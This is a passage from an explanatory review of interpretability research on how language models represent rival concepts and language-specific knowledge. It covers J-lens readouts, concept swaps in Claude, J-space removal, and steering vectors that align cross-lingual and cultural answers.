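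False friends could also have a separate route for each language's meaning, but there is less reason to expect this than with idioms. A model has to learn an idiom's figurative meaning as a unit, while it can build the literal meaning from the separate words. The two meanings of a false friend like "room" do not differ in this way.

### When a definition conflicts with the usual meaning

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, created rival readings by giving familiar English words new definitions. In one prompt, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model has to use only the glossary to name a word related to "doctor". The correct answer is "forest", and the familiar rival is "hospital". A control prompt replaces "doctor" with a word that has weaker associations, such as "class". The test measures

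preference = log p(forest) − log p(hospital)

interference = preference with "class" − preference with "doctor"

For this item, Gemma 2 2B's preference for "forest" averaged 16.6 with several control words and fell to 8.0 with "doctor", an interference of 8.6. The model still strongly preferred "forest", so the usual meaning affected the scores without changing the answer. A test of answers alone would have missed this effect.

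Average interference ranged from 1.3 to 2.7 across all 11 models. It was generally larger when the model more strongly preferred the familiar rival in a prompt without the new definition. This did not hold when the prompt defined a word as its opposite, such as "small" as "big".

Wang then used activation patching on these opposites in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Copying activity from the control prompt at three positions (the defined word, its new meaning and the later question word) restored almost all of the lost preference. The researcher repeated this but took the activity for the new meaning from an unrelated item. The table shows how the scores changed in Gemma 2 2B:

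| Source of the activity for the new meaning | Correct answer | Familiar rival | Correct answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same item | +0.2 | −3.7 | +3.9 |
| An unrelated item | −8.0 | −6.0 | −2.0 |

The rival lost more in the second case, but the correct answer lost even more. Weakening a rival therefore does not restore the correct answer if the intervention also removes support for that answer. The unrelated item usually had a different word as its new meaning, so some of the loss may come from inserting the wrong word rather than from breaking its link to the definition. Wang acknowledges this and suggests using an unrelated item with the same new meaning.

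The earlier *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) examined a similar conflict, between facts and counterfactual statements. It traced how one of several mechanisms comes to dominate the prediction, and identified attention positions that control the strength of some of them. In both studies the prompt supplied one side of the conflict, whereas a false friend would have to activate both sides from what the model learned in training.

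### Chinese tokens on ambiguous English text

A model might also represent that a text is ambiguous without representing each possible reading. Researchers who reproduced the J-lens on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B found preliminary signs of this. The readouts for some ambiguous English sentences contained Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" or "this sentence". For example, these tokens appeared at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,", which is unexpected and suggests a song or a poem. "Song" or "poem" appeared in the readouts shortly afterwards.

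The tokens also appeared for crossword clues, tweets and wordplay, but much less often for Wikipedia articles. They became rarer when the researchers added text that clarified the meaning. Steering the model away from them made it worse at identifying the right context. However, the researchers selected their example outputs by hand, and steering can damage a model's performance in general.

The tokens probably don't reflect a Chinese concept competing with an English one. The J-lens shows only single tokens, and Qwen's vocabulary has one for the Chinese phrase but probably not for "what does it mean". The researchers suspect that other models represent the same idea but have no token that would make it visible. The tokens may indicate that the model is resolving an ambiguity, but they don't name the possible readings, so they don't show that it is comparing two interpretations.

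### Two countries in one word

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a more direct test of how a model chooses between two concepts. The researchers took English sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries:

blend = a × vector for country A + (1 − a) × vector for country B

The researchers used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and increased the blending weight a from 0 to 1. At every layer, they measured where the model's activity lay between its values for the two unblended countries. In the early layers, the activity moved smoothly from one country's value to the other's as a increased. In layers from about 38% of the way through the model onward, it stayed near one value as a increased, then switched abruptly to the other.

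Because an average could hide such a choice, the researchers also looked at single runs with the most ambiguous blends. In the early layers, most runs were near the halfway point between the two countries, but by the middle of the model most were close to one or the other. The part of the activity that the J-lens can read separated slightly earlier than the rest.

This is good evidence that a model can settle on one of two readings well before it answers. It is weaker evidence of suppression, because the measure places both countries on a single line. Moving towards one means moving away from the other, whether the first became stronger or the second weaker. Also, real text doesn't contain blended words. In the ambulance question, the model would have to infer both Japan and the United States, and could do so at different positions.

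### How many concepts fit at once

The same study found that about 25 J-lens directions were typically active at one position, but several of them can belong to one idea. After the model read only "shark", for example, its readout included "whale", "fish" and "ocean".

The researchers therefore gave the model lists of 80 words and counted a word as present if it was among the top 25 in the readout. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read were present at each comma across all the middle and later layers combined, but only one or two were present at a single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole list was present after the model had read the first few words, including words it had not yet reached. If the list changed from animals to colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals.

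This displacement may not be competition, because the readout only ranks words. If 25 colour words become stronger, they can push "whale" out of the top 25 even if the activity for "whale" has not changed. To show that the colours weakened the animals, the researchers would have to track the strength of the animal directions.

Another experiment tested whether two concepts exclude each other. Claude had to copy an unrelated sentence while concentrating on two concepts, and the researchers checked whether both appeared in the top 10 at the same token. For comparison, they used separate prompts for each concept to estimate how often the two would coincide by chance.

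| Claude had to concentrate on | Second present when the first was | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals | 46% | 53% |
| A concept and a calculation, such as 3² − 2 | 9% | 29% |

Two concepts therefore shared a position about as often as expected by chance. A concept and a calculation rarely did, and the calculation's result appeared in the readouts less often when the model also had to concentrate on a concept (72% of runs, down from 95%). The limit seems to depend on what the model is doing, not only on the number of concepts. But citrus fruits and farm animals are not rival interpretations of the same words, so the model had no reason to choose between them.

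A concept can also make the model less likely to say its name. In one test, a sentence mentioned croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name a country that the sentence did not describe. Across 63 such items, removing the direction for the implied concept (here, France) in the earlier of the layers that the J-lens can read made the model wrongly name that concept about five times as often. The same change had little effect when the task was to name the concept. So the most active concept is not always the one the model is about to say, and strengthening it could sometimes make its name less likely.

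### A test with two languages

No published experiment appears to have found both meanings of a false friend inside a model, weakened one and measured the effect on the other, though the methods exist. Researchers could put "gift" in a text that mixes English and German, so that either meaning is possible, and use the J-lens to look for "present" (the English meaning) and "poison" (the German one) in the same run. Neither word is spelled like "gift", which would reduce the effect of the shared spelling. They could then weaken one meaning and check whether the other strengthens in later layers more than unrelated words do. Repeating the test with cognates such as "blind" would show how much of the effect comes from the spelling.

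Even a clear result would leave open whether the concepts themselves are language-specific. A present and a poison are different things in any language, so a model could represent both with shared concepts and use the language only to decide which one "gift" refers to. To find competition between language-specific concepts, researchers would need two versions of what is supposedly the same concept. One candidate is knowing how to ski. Most Japanese speakers say that someone who has only read about skiing knows how to ski, but few English speakers do. If a model has a separate concept for each language, a question that mixes the two languages could activate both concepts, and weakening the Japanese one should make the model more likely to answer that the person doesn't know how to ski.

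## What happens to the answer when the dominant concept is replaced?

If the strongest concept in a model decides the answer, replacing it with another concept should change the answer to match the new one. Anthropic's researchers tested this on Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Most of their tests were in English and used ordinary concepts such as spiders and countries. The results are good evidence about whether a concept causes an answer, but much weaker evidence about whether the concept's content depends on a language.

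### How a concept swap works

The swap relies on the directions that the J-lens assigns to words. For each layer, the researchers first calculate a table of numbers, J:

J at layer j = average of (change in the final stream at position t′ ÷ small change in the stream at layer j and position t)

The average covers a thousand texts of 128 tokens each, every position t in them, and every position t′ at or after t. Each entry in the table links one number in the stream at layer j to one number in the final stream. If raising the first number by 0.01 raises the second by 0.02 in one text and by 0.04 in another, the ratios are 2 and 4, so the entry is 3. The readout is then

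readout = softmax(unembedding matrix × norm(J × activity))

where norm rescales the numbers to a standard size. Leaving out J gives the logit lens.

Multiplying the unembedding matrix by J produces one direction for every token in the vocabulary, including one for "France" and one for "China". In a concept swap, the researchers work out how strongly two of these directions contribute to the activity and exchange the strengths:

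new activity = activity + (strength of A − strength of B) × (direction B − direction A)

Suppose the stream has only three numbers. Concept A has the direction (1, 0, 0), concept B has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activity is (3, 0.8, 2). The first two numbers of the activity equal 2.4 times direction A plus 1 times direction B. Swapping the strengths, 2.4 and 1, gives 1 times direction A plus 2.4 times direction B, so the activity becomes (2.44, 1.92, 2). The third number stays the same because both directions have a zero in that position.

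The researchers have to work out both strengths together because the directions overlap. If they measured each one separately, B would appear to have a strength of 2.44 instead of 1, since much of A also points towards B. The swap leaves A with B's old strength rather than removing it. A double-strength swap doubles the change, taking A from 2.4 to −0.4 and B from 1 to 3.8. A is then below zero and B is stronger than A originally was, so this is no longer a simple exchange.

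In most of the experiments, the researchers made the swap at every token position and across a range of middle layers, which leaves the model little opportunity to restore the original concept.

### Opposites in Chinese

When Claude was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", swapping the English directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed its answer from *da* ("big") to *chang* ("long").

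"Long" is not the opposite of "small", so the model did not work out a new answer. It output the replacement in Chinese, which means an answer's content can change without affecting its language. English-labelled directions can influence a Chinese answer, but they probably overlap with the Chinese ones, so the swap may have changed a meaning common to both languages rather than a specifically English one.

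Anthropic researchers had already changed other parts of this question in 2025. They gave an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same prompt in English, French and Chinese, and intervened on features from a cross-layer transcoder. In separate experiments, they replaced the operation, the word and the language:

| Original features | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Opposite of" | "Synonym of", from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
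| "Small" | "Hot", from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| The language of the prompt | Another language | The opposite of "small" in the other language |

Replacing "small" with "hot" is more informative than replacing "big" with "long", because the model had to find the opposite of a concept that was not in the text. The features for "hot" came from English but also worked in French and Chinese, so the three languages must share much of this computation. Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to remain in all three simplified graphs.

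English had an advantage near the output. The shared features for saying "large" often had stronger direct links to the English words than to the French or Chinese ones. The French and Chinese words depended more on features for a word in a particular language. The researchers conclude that the representation is multilingual but that English is the default output.

In the English graph, a feature for an English opening quotation mark also inhibited a feature that promotes words for "large" in languages like French and makes the English word less likely. But this competition is over which word to write, and both words could express the same concept.

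The concept swap gives the new concept no more strength than the old one had, whereas the 2025 interventions used much less natural strengths. To turn opposites into synonyms, the researchers set the synonym features to six times their activity in the original English prompt, and the output changed only at about four times that activity. The swap's effect is therefore less likely to come merely from pushing the model into an abnormal state.

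### From spiders to countries

The first factual tests used two-step questions, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When the researchers replaced the concept "spider" with "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, replacing each unspoken concept with a random one from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the most likely one 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Directions from the logit lens and the tuned lens worked less often in all three models.

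The same swap can also change the answers to several questions. When the researchers replaced France with China, Claude named Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Later parts of the model must have used the new country to find the fact needed for each question, because a swap that only made one word more likely could not have produced three different answers.

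The researchers tested this with countries, months, animals and number words. For each category, they wrote four types of question and used four concepts, which gave 12 swaps per type and 192 in total. The new answer came first in 76 of the 192 cases. Swaps succeeded most often for countries, in 42 of 48 cases, and never for number words. They worked for some months but rarely for animals, with 34 successes out of 96 for the two categories together. Doubling the strength raised the total number of successes to 101.

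When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the correct answer for the original concept and ranked the new answer lower. Most failures involved concepts whose directions were weakly active before the swap. Number words had the weakest directions and countries the strongest.

This pattern follows partly from the method. A swap moves the activity in proportion to the difference between the two strengths, which was 1.4 in the three-number example. If A had started at 1.2 instead of 2.4, the difference would have been 0.2, and the swap would have moved the activity only a seventh as far. A swap may therefore fail only because the intervention was small.

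A failed swap may also mean that the word's direction poorly captures how the model represents the concept. The researchers suggest this for small numbers, but they also consider that the model may calculate with them in a part of its activity that the J-lens can't read. Either way, a failed swap isn't good evidence that a concept has no effect on the answer.

### When the replaced concept is a language

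The researchers also swapped the names of languages, in the test that combined short passages with different tasks. The passages never mentioned the language they were written in. The table gives the full results for the Spanish passage when the researchers swapped Spanish for French:

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
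| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language, with a French sentence inserted | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the model's answers about the language changed to match the swap in nearly every trial, but its continuations and its detection of inserted sentences hardly changed. *J-Space* (2026), an introduction to the method, suggests that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact. One supports automatic language processing, and the other makes "Spanish" available for answering questions.

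The direction for "Spanish" is therefore not what keeps the model writing in Spanish. In the antonym example, the J-lens showed the word "Chinese" before the Chinese answer, and the researchers suggest that this word represents the language the model has to translate its answer into. They may be right, but they did not report swapping the word, and the Spanish passages show that a model can represent the name of a language without using it to choose its output language.

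The continuation might also have stayed in Spanish for a simpler reason. The researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens, so the model may still have picked up the language from the unchanged activity in the passage. Swapping at every position in both would test this.

The change of author is more relevant to factual differences between languages. García Márquez wrote in Spanish and Hugo in French, and the model reached each name through a concept of the language that it had inferred from the text. A model could similarly infer Japan from a question in Japanese and use that to find the ambulance number. The dominant concept would then be a country or a language, and the concept of an ambulance could be the same in both languages.

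### Is the answer already in the concept?

A swap can change an answer without changing the model's reasoning. The direction for "spider" might overlap with the one for "8", and the direction for "ant" with the one for "6". Swapping the animals would then partly swap the numbers, so the answer could change even if the model didn't use the new animal.

To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. If the animal swap relied on hidden numbers, both kinds should work at the same depth. But swaps of the unspoken concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the model, so Claude seems to use the concept before it works out the answer.

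An arithmetic problem provides even better evidence. To calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passes through 21 and 42 before it reaches 49. The researchers inserted the number 63 at different steps:

| Swap | New answer | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 42 for 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| 21 for 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
| "Doubled" for "tripled" | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |

Each new answer became the model's top prediction. The direction for 63 was the same in the first two cases, so an answer hidden in that direction can't explain why one case produced 70 and the other 133. The later steps must have operated on the inserted number.

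Swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, even though both numbers are in the text. The researchers conclude that the first addition takes place outside the activity the J-lens can read. Swapping the result of a step can therefore change the answer even when swapping its inputs has little effect.

A swap can also affect words before the one it targets. Claude was completing a couplet after the line "The soldier marched into the night" and planned to end the next line with "fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

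Neel Nanda, who studies the internal mechanisms of language models, considers a different explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general sense of Frenchness with "capital city" and arrive at Paris without representing France as a separate step. Nanda thinks this is unlikely because swapping France and swapping Paris would then work about equally well at the same layers, and in Claude they did not. But on some prompts he examined in Qwen, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer did work about equally well, so the timing result may not hold for every question or model.

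### Inside and outside the J-space

The J-space is the researchers' name for the part of a model's activity that a small number of J-lens directions, usually at most 25, can reproduce. To test whether this part has a special role, they needed a way to represent a concept without the J-lens.

For each unspoken concept, such as China, they collected prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different questions about it. They averaged the activity over these prompts and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They then divided the result into a J-space part, which typically accounted for 10–15% of its variation, and the remainder. The table shows how often swapping each part changed the answer as expected in 90 two-step questions:

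| What the researchers swapped | Answer followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The J-space part of the separate representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

The J-space part, though much smaller than the remainder, had more than twice its effect. The last row shows that the remainder worked mostly by changing the J-space in later layers. So for these questions, a concept influences the answer mostly through the J-space.

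Some of this advantage is built into the method, because the J-lens identifies directions by their average effect on what the model says. But the direction for "China" is the one that tends to make a model say "China", whereas the test required a different word, such as the name of China's capital. Choosing directions this way could not have guaranteed that result.

In another test, Claude had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When the researchers swapped "soccer" for "rugby", Claude said it had thought of rugby. Over many such trials, the replacement became one of the model's five most likely answers in 88% of cases with the J-lens directions, 59% with the J-space part of a separate representation, and 5% with the rest of that representation. The built-in advantage matters more in this test because the researchers measured the probability of the same word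 that defined the direction, so a large effect was to be expected.

### Removing concepts instead of replacing them

A swap can show that a direction can change an answer. To test whether a model depends on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position, across layer ranges of different widths. They kept the directions for the ten words the unaltered model was most likely to output next, so that they wouldn't just delete the answer.

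Removal over the widest range reduced Claude's accuracy on two-step questions from almost perfect to nearly zero. But Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on finding answers in a passage, judging sentiment and judging whether sentences were grammatical. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

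The researchers include one-step factual recall among the abilities that do not need the J-space, but the evidence is mixed. Without the J-space, Claude's MMLU scores held up, but its scores on TriviaQA, which requires the model to produce an answer instead of choosing one, fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Trivia questions can give clues to their subject instead of naming it, so the model may first have to work out the subject silently. It is safer to conclude that Claude can still recognise many correct answers without the J-space and can probably recall some simple facts.

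Translation performance also fell below that of Haiku 4.5. Claude can therefore continue a Spanish passage without using the direction for "Spanish", but it seems to need the J-space to express a given meaning in another language. This makes it more plausible that the word "Chinese" had some role in the antonym example.

If simple recall survives removal, it may seem odd that swapping France for China changes the answer to "The capital of France is". The question names the country and takes only one step. But the model could have two routes to the same answer. Suppose that a route outside the J-space adds 3 to the score of "Paris" and a route through the J-space adds 4:

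| | Score of "Paris" | Score of "Beijing" |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0 |
| J-space removed | 3 | 0 |
| France swapped for China | 3 | 4 |

Removing the J-space lowers the score of "Paris", but the other route is enough to keep it in first place. The swap removes the J-space route's support for "Paris" and adds support for "Beijing", so the answer changes even though the model didn't need that route to answer correctly. The swap could change the answer even if the J-space route contributed nothing in ordinary use, provided that later layers respond to a strong China direction when researchers insert one.

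A successful swap on a one-step question is therefore evidence that the model can use a concept, but not that it normally depends on it. The evidence that the model depends on a concept is much stronger for two-step questions, because swapping the concept redirects the answer and removing it makes the model fail.

Many of the questions that models answer differently in different languages are closer to simple recall. A model may recall where someone was born without using an intermediate concept. The ambulance question is more like a two-step question because the model has to identify a country first, unless it has linked the Japanese phrase directly to 119. If it has, removing Japan from the J-space would have little effect on the answer, even if swapping it for the United States produced 911.

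### Other models and longer words

Nanda and two other researchers replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. They used only 25 texts to calculate the J-lens, which is reasonable because the original researchers got nearly the same quality in Claude with 10 texts as with a thousand. Anthropic had asked Nanda for the review, shared a draft of the study in advance, and published the review in a collection of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. The replication makes it unlikely that the results depend on something peculiar to Claude, but it covered only some of the experiments.

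Others have applied the method to smaller models. *JLence* reproduces it from scratch for versions of Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The effects it calculated were within about 1–2% of those of small direct changes, which confirms the calculation but not the interpretation of the directions. *J-Space* reproduced the readout but not the swap. It applied the J-lens to a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, given the beginning of a sentence about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" was the top word in layers 22 to 24 of 34, followed by words such as "legs" and "claws".

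Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Its developers found it easy to make swaps too strong in smaller models, so they had to limit those swaps to fewer layers. Researchers comparing success rates between models will therefore have to adjust the intervention for each one, which gives them some freedom to choose settings that work.

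One independent experimenter got poor results with the J-lens on OpenAI's old GPT-2 models. In the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested. A version with 355 million parameters gave almost the same result. Using more texts and changing the settings didn't help.

Predicting the next token is a poor test of the J-lens, however. In the Claude study, the J-lens was the worst of three lenses at this task but the best at finding unspoken concepts. The GPT-2 experimenter also found that it was worse at predicting the few tokens after the next one. This is stronger evidence against the lens, because the method is supposed to capture what a model may say later. But the experimenter did not look for unspoken concepts or try any swaps, and GPT-2 may be too small to have many of the intermediate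 steps that the J-lens finds in Claude. The result is a good reason to validate the lens on each new model, but it doesn't contradict the swap results in Claude.

The J-lens only covers single tokens, which is a more serious limitation for multilingual research. The composer Tchaikovsky, for example, appears only as the fragment "tch". The Claude researchers therefore developed an alternative, the template lens, for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write passages that led up to it and averaged the model's activity just before the word would appear. They then calculated the direction that best separated this activity from the activity before other words.

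When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, Claude answered "Russian". Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer to "German". The reverse swap also worked, but swapping the fragments "tch" and "beeth" did not. In a test with 112 pairs of concepts, J-lens swaps were much less successful when a concept was longer than one token, while template swaps worked about equally well at every length. But the template lens, much like the tuned lens, learns from the model's upcoming output, so it sometimes shows the final answer too early.

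Tokenizers often split words into more pieces in languages with less training text, so the basic J-lens probably works best for English concepts and may miss a concept that exists mainly in another language. "Emergency number" would be difficult even in English because it is two words. For now, it is easier to test how the country affects the answer to the ambulance question than to test how a supposedly Japanese concept of an emergency number affects it.

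### Rivals that the researchers chose

The researchers chose the replacement in each of these swaps. For the two-step questions, they picked it at random from the same category. In the test with sports and other categories, they avoided the model's ten most likely answers. The swaps still often worked, so a replacement doesn't have to be a serious candidate beforehand.

A successful swap is no evidence that concepts compete. If replacing Japan with the United States changes the number the model gives for calling an ambulance from 119 to 911, then the country can affect the answer. But the United States concept may have been inactive until the researchers inserted it. The swap also wouldn't show that the model has separate Japanese and English concepts of an ambulance.

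To find out whether a rival concept was already present, researchers have to weaken the dominant one without adding another. In ordinary text, removing the J-space left most of Claude's next-word predictions intact. Where a prediction did change, the continuation was more generic in the study's examples, so no particular rival seems to have been ready to replace the dominant concept. In one example, Claude had used a botanist's nationality to predict part of a text about a species name. Without the J-space, it still wrote fluently but no longer used the nationality.

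In one of the 2025 experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, inhibiting the dominant concept changed the model's answer. The prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with pain in the upper right abdomen, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. The model suggested asking about visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia were active, as were weaker ones for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts. When the researchers inhibited the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

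Here, both diagnoses were present before the intervention, and the weaker one then determined the answer without being amplified. This is much closer to competition than a swap is, although it is a single English prompt. The researchers didn't report whether the features for the weaker diagnosis became stronger, so the dominant one may not have been suppressing it.

The ambulance question would be harder to interpret. If removing the Japan concept from a Japanese question produced 911, the United States concept might already have been competing with it. But 911 might also be the model's default answer when no country concept is active. Researchers could distinguish these explanations only by checking whether the United States concept was active before they removed the Japan concept.

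## Can an intervention move a model from one language's answer to another's?

A concept swap replaces one chosen concept with another, such as France with China. Broader interventions are meant to make a model answer many questions as it would in another language or for another country. Suppose one of them changes a model's answer to the English ambulance question from 911 to 119. The intervention may have made accessible a Japanese answer that the model already had but wasn't using. It may instead have changed the country the model assumes, so that it retrieved the number for Japan. Or the intervention itself may have contained information that favored 119 and added it to the model. To find out which, researchers need to know what information the intervention contained and which other answers it changed.

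### What goes into a steering vector

Most of these interventions use a contrastive steering vector. Researchers run the model on pairs of texts that differ in a particular way and average the differences in activity at one layer:

steering vector = average over all pairs of (activity for the wanted version − activity for the unwanted version)

Suppose the stream has only two numbers. For one question, the wanted version gives (5, 3) and the unwanted version (4, 1), a difference of (1, 2). For another, the two versions give (2, 6) and (3, 4), a difference of (−1, 2). The average difference is (0, 2). The changes in the first number cancel out, and the vector keeps the increase of 2 in the second number, which both questions share.

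The pairs therefore determine what a vector can contain. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs two responses to the same dilemma, one for each pole of a cultural value, without mentioning any country. If such a vector made a model's answers more typical of Japan, it would have done so by imposing a value common there, which would not show that the model had switched to a Japanese point of view.

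### Answering in English as if in German

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, from July 2026, tested whether a model can answer English questions as it would answer them in another language. The dataset covers six languages (English, German, Spanish, Bulgarian, Swedish and Korean) and seven relations, including citizenship, occupation and capital city. Many questions have more than one right answer. For example, the chess champion Boris Spassky was a citizen of the Soviet Union and later of France.

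The researcher asked four models each question repeatedly, varying the wording, and used GPT-5.1 to convert the answers into a standard English form. If P and Q are the shares of each answer in two languages, and M is the average of P and Q, the Jensen–Shannon distance is

distance = √(½ × sum of P × log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ × sum of Q × log₂(Q ÷ M))

The distance is 0 if each answer has the same share in both languages and 1 if the two languages have no answers in common. Suppose a model calls Spassky French in all ten of its English answers, but in German calls him French five times and Russian five times. The distance is then 0.56.

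The average distance ranged from 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 between Bulgarian and Korean. The average was 0.41 for occupations but 0.13 for capitals, which rarely have a second valid answer. Some of this distance comes from random variation between sets of ten answers.

The interventions used only Gemma 3 12B and three target languages. One was a persona prompt, which told the model to adopt the perspective of a typical person from Germany, Spain or Bulgaria. For steering, the researcher paired an answer the model preferred in the target language with one it preferred in English, both as answers to the same English question. A third method fine-tuned the model on the same pairs. The table shows the distance between the English answers and those in the target language, for questions on which the two had differed:

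| Target language | Unchanged | Persona prompt | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.583 | 0.490 | 0.504 | 0.501 |
| German | 0.524 | 0.396 | 0.436 | 0.458 |
| Spanish | 0.466 | 0.411 | 0.436 | 0.462 |

All three methods brought the answers closer together, although the changes for Spanish could be due to chance. Closer answers are not necessarily more accurate, because the target was the model's answer in the other language, whether or not it was correct.

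To see whether the change extended beyond such facts, the researcher wrote 50 questions per language about everyday situations, with help from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They were in English and named no country. One asks how to dispose of empty plastic bottles. The English-centred answer is the recycling bin at home, and the German one is the machine at the supermarket that refunds the deposit. The table shows how often the model chose the local answer:

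| Country | Unchanged | Persona prompt | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 46% | 86% | 46% | 44% |
| Germany | 32% | 86% | 32% | 32% |
| Spain | 20% | 86% | 22% | 22% |

The German steering vector seems to have affected only the kinds of answers it was derived from. If it had made the model assume it was in Germany, the answer about the bottles should have changed too. The persona prompt did change which country the model assumed, and the model evidently already knew many of the local customs. The study concludes that inconsistency between languages is at least partly "a selection problem", which is reasonable for these questions. But the prompt named the country, so its success is not evidence of separate German-language concepts.

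Steering also did more damage than the persona prompt on facts that had needed no correction. It changed the distribution of answers about five times as much, usually in the wrong direction. In one setting, the Bulgarian vector moved answers further from the target for 182 subjects and closer for only 36.

### Naming a country and using its language

GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but when asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green, the usual colour there. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and measures how often models fail to use local knowledge that they have.

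Their questions offered an American answer and a local one. For example, the model had to guess whether the user lived in Chicago or Istanbul. The researchers compared accuracy when an English question named the country ("I live in Turkey") with accuracy when the question was in Turkish and named no country. They did the same for French, Russian and Bengali. They also tested what happened when the prompt stated the user's language but not the country:

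| Model | Language of the question only | Language stated | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.4% | 83.8% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.9% | 87.2% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5% | 64.5% | 89.8% |

In most of these models, the name of a language was almost as useful as the name of a country. Similarly, swapping Spanish for French in Claude changed the author the model named but not the language it wrote in. A model can use the concept of a language to work out a local answer, but text in that language does not always activate the concept strongly enough.

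The first and last columns also differ in the language of most of the questions, so some of the gap may come from models being better at English. That can't be the whole explanation, because putting a local word such as "borscht" or "ruble" in front of the Russian questions cut the gap in Gemma 2 9B from 39 to 10 percentage points. Caution may also account for some of the gap. When the prompt gave no cultural context, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities, which is a reasonable response to being asked to guess where the user lives.

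To find where the model chooses the local answer, the researchers used activation patching on Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. They copied the activity at the last position of a Russian question, with options labelled A and B, into the English version, with options labelled 1 and 2. Copying at an early layer had little effect. Copying at a late layer made the model output a letter, so the copied activity already contained the finished answer. Copying at about layers 23 to 30 often made the model give the number of the local option, so the copied activity could change the choice before it contained a label. Copying from a question that named the country worked at the same layers but had a stronger effect.

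The researchers suggest that these layers are where the model adapts its answer to a culture. However, the two questions had the same options, so the copied activity may have represented "Sergey", the Russian name the model had chosen, rather than a general preference for Russian answers.

### One vector for many questions

The steering experiments are better evidence of a general preference. To get a steering vector, Veselovsky and colleagues subtracted the model's activity on questions that didn't name a country from its activity on the same questions with a country named. A vector computed only from questions about people's names raised the share of local answers about cities from 47% to 90%. For questions about topics such as food, traditions and laws, the share rose from 48% to 62%, compared with 84% when the prompt named the country. A vector computed from questions about names can't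 contain these facts, so they must have come from the model. Vectors computed from English questions also worked in other languages.

These results fit a changed assumption about the country. But one of the two options was always American, so the vector might only have meant "not American". The researchers therefore repeated the test with one option from each of five countries. They also built a "universal" vector for each country by averaging the vectors for the others:

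| Local answer for | Unchanged | Universal vector | Country's own vector | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 41.8% | 53.7% | 71.9% | 86.3% |
| France | 23.3% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 86.0% |
| Russia | 28.6% | 56.5% | 54.2% | 91.4% |
| Turkey | 28.5% | 44.1% | 52.6% | 84.1% |
| United States | 21.9% | 37.1% | 59.6% | 84.8% |

The universal vector for Turkey contained nothing from the Turkish examples, so the model probably inferred Turkey from the language of the question. The vector may make the model rely more on that inference. A shared mechanism would then produce different answers in different languages without language-specific concepts.

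The evidence for a universal vector is preliminary, as the researchers acknowledge. With two options, subtracting the vector worked best for American answers, as we would expect if it meant "not American". With five options, adding it worked better. In French, even a country's own vector had little effect, and naming the country worked far better.

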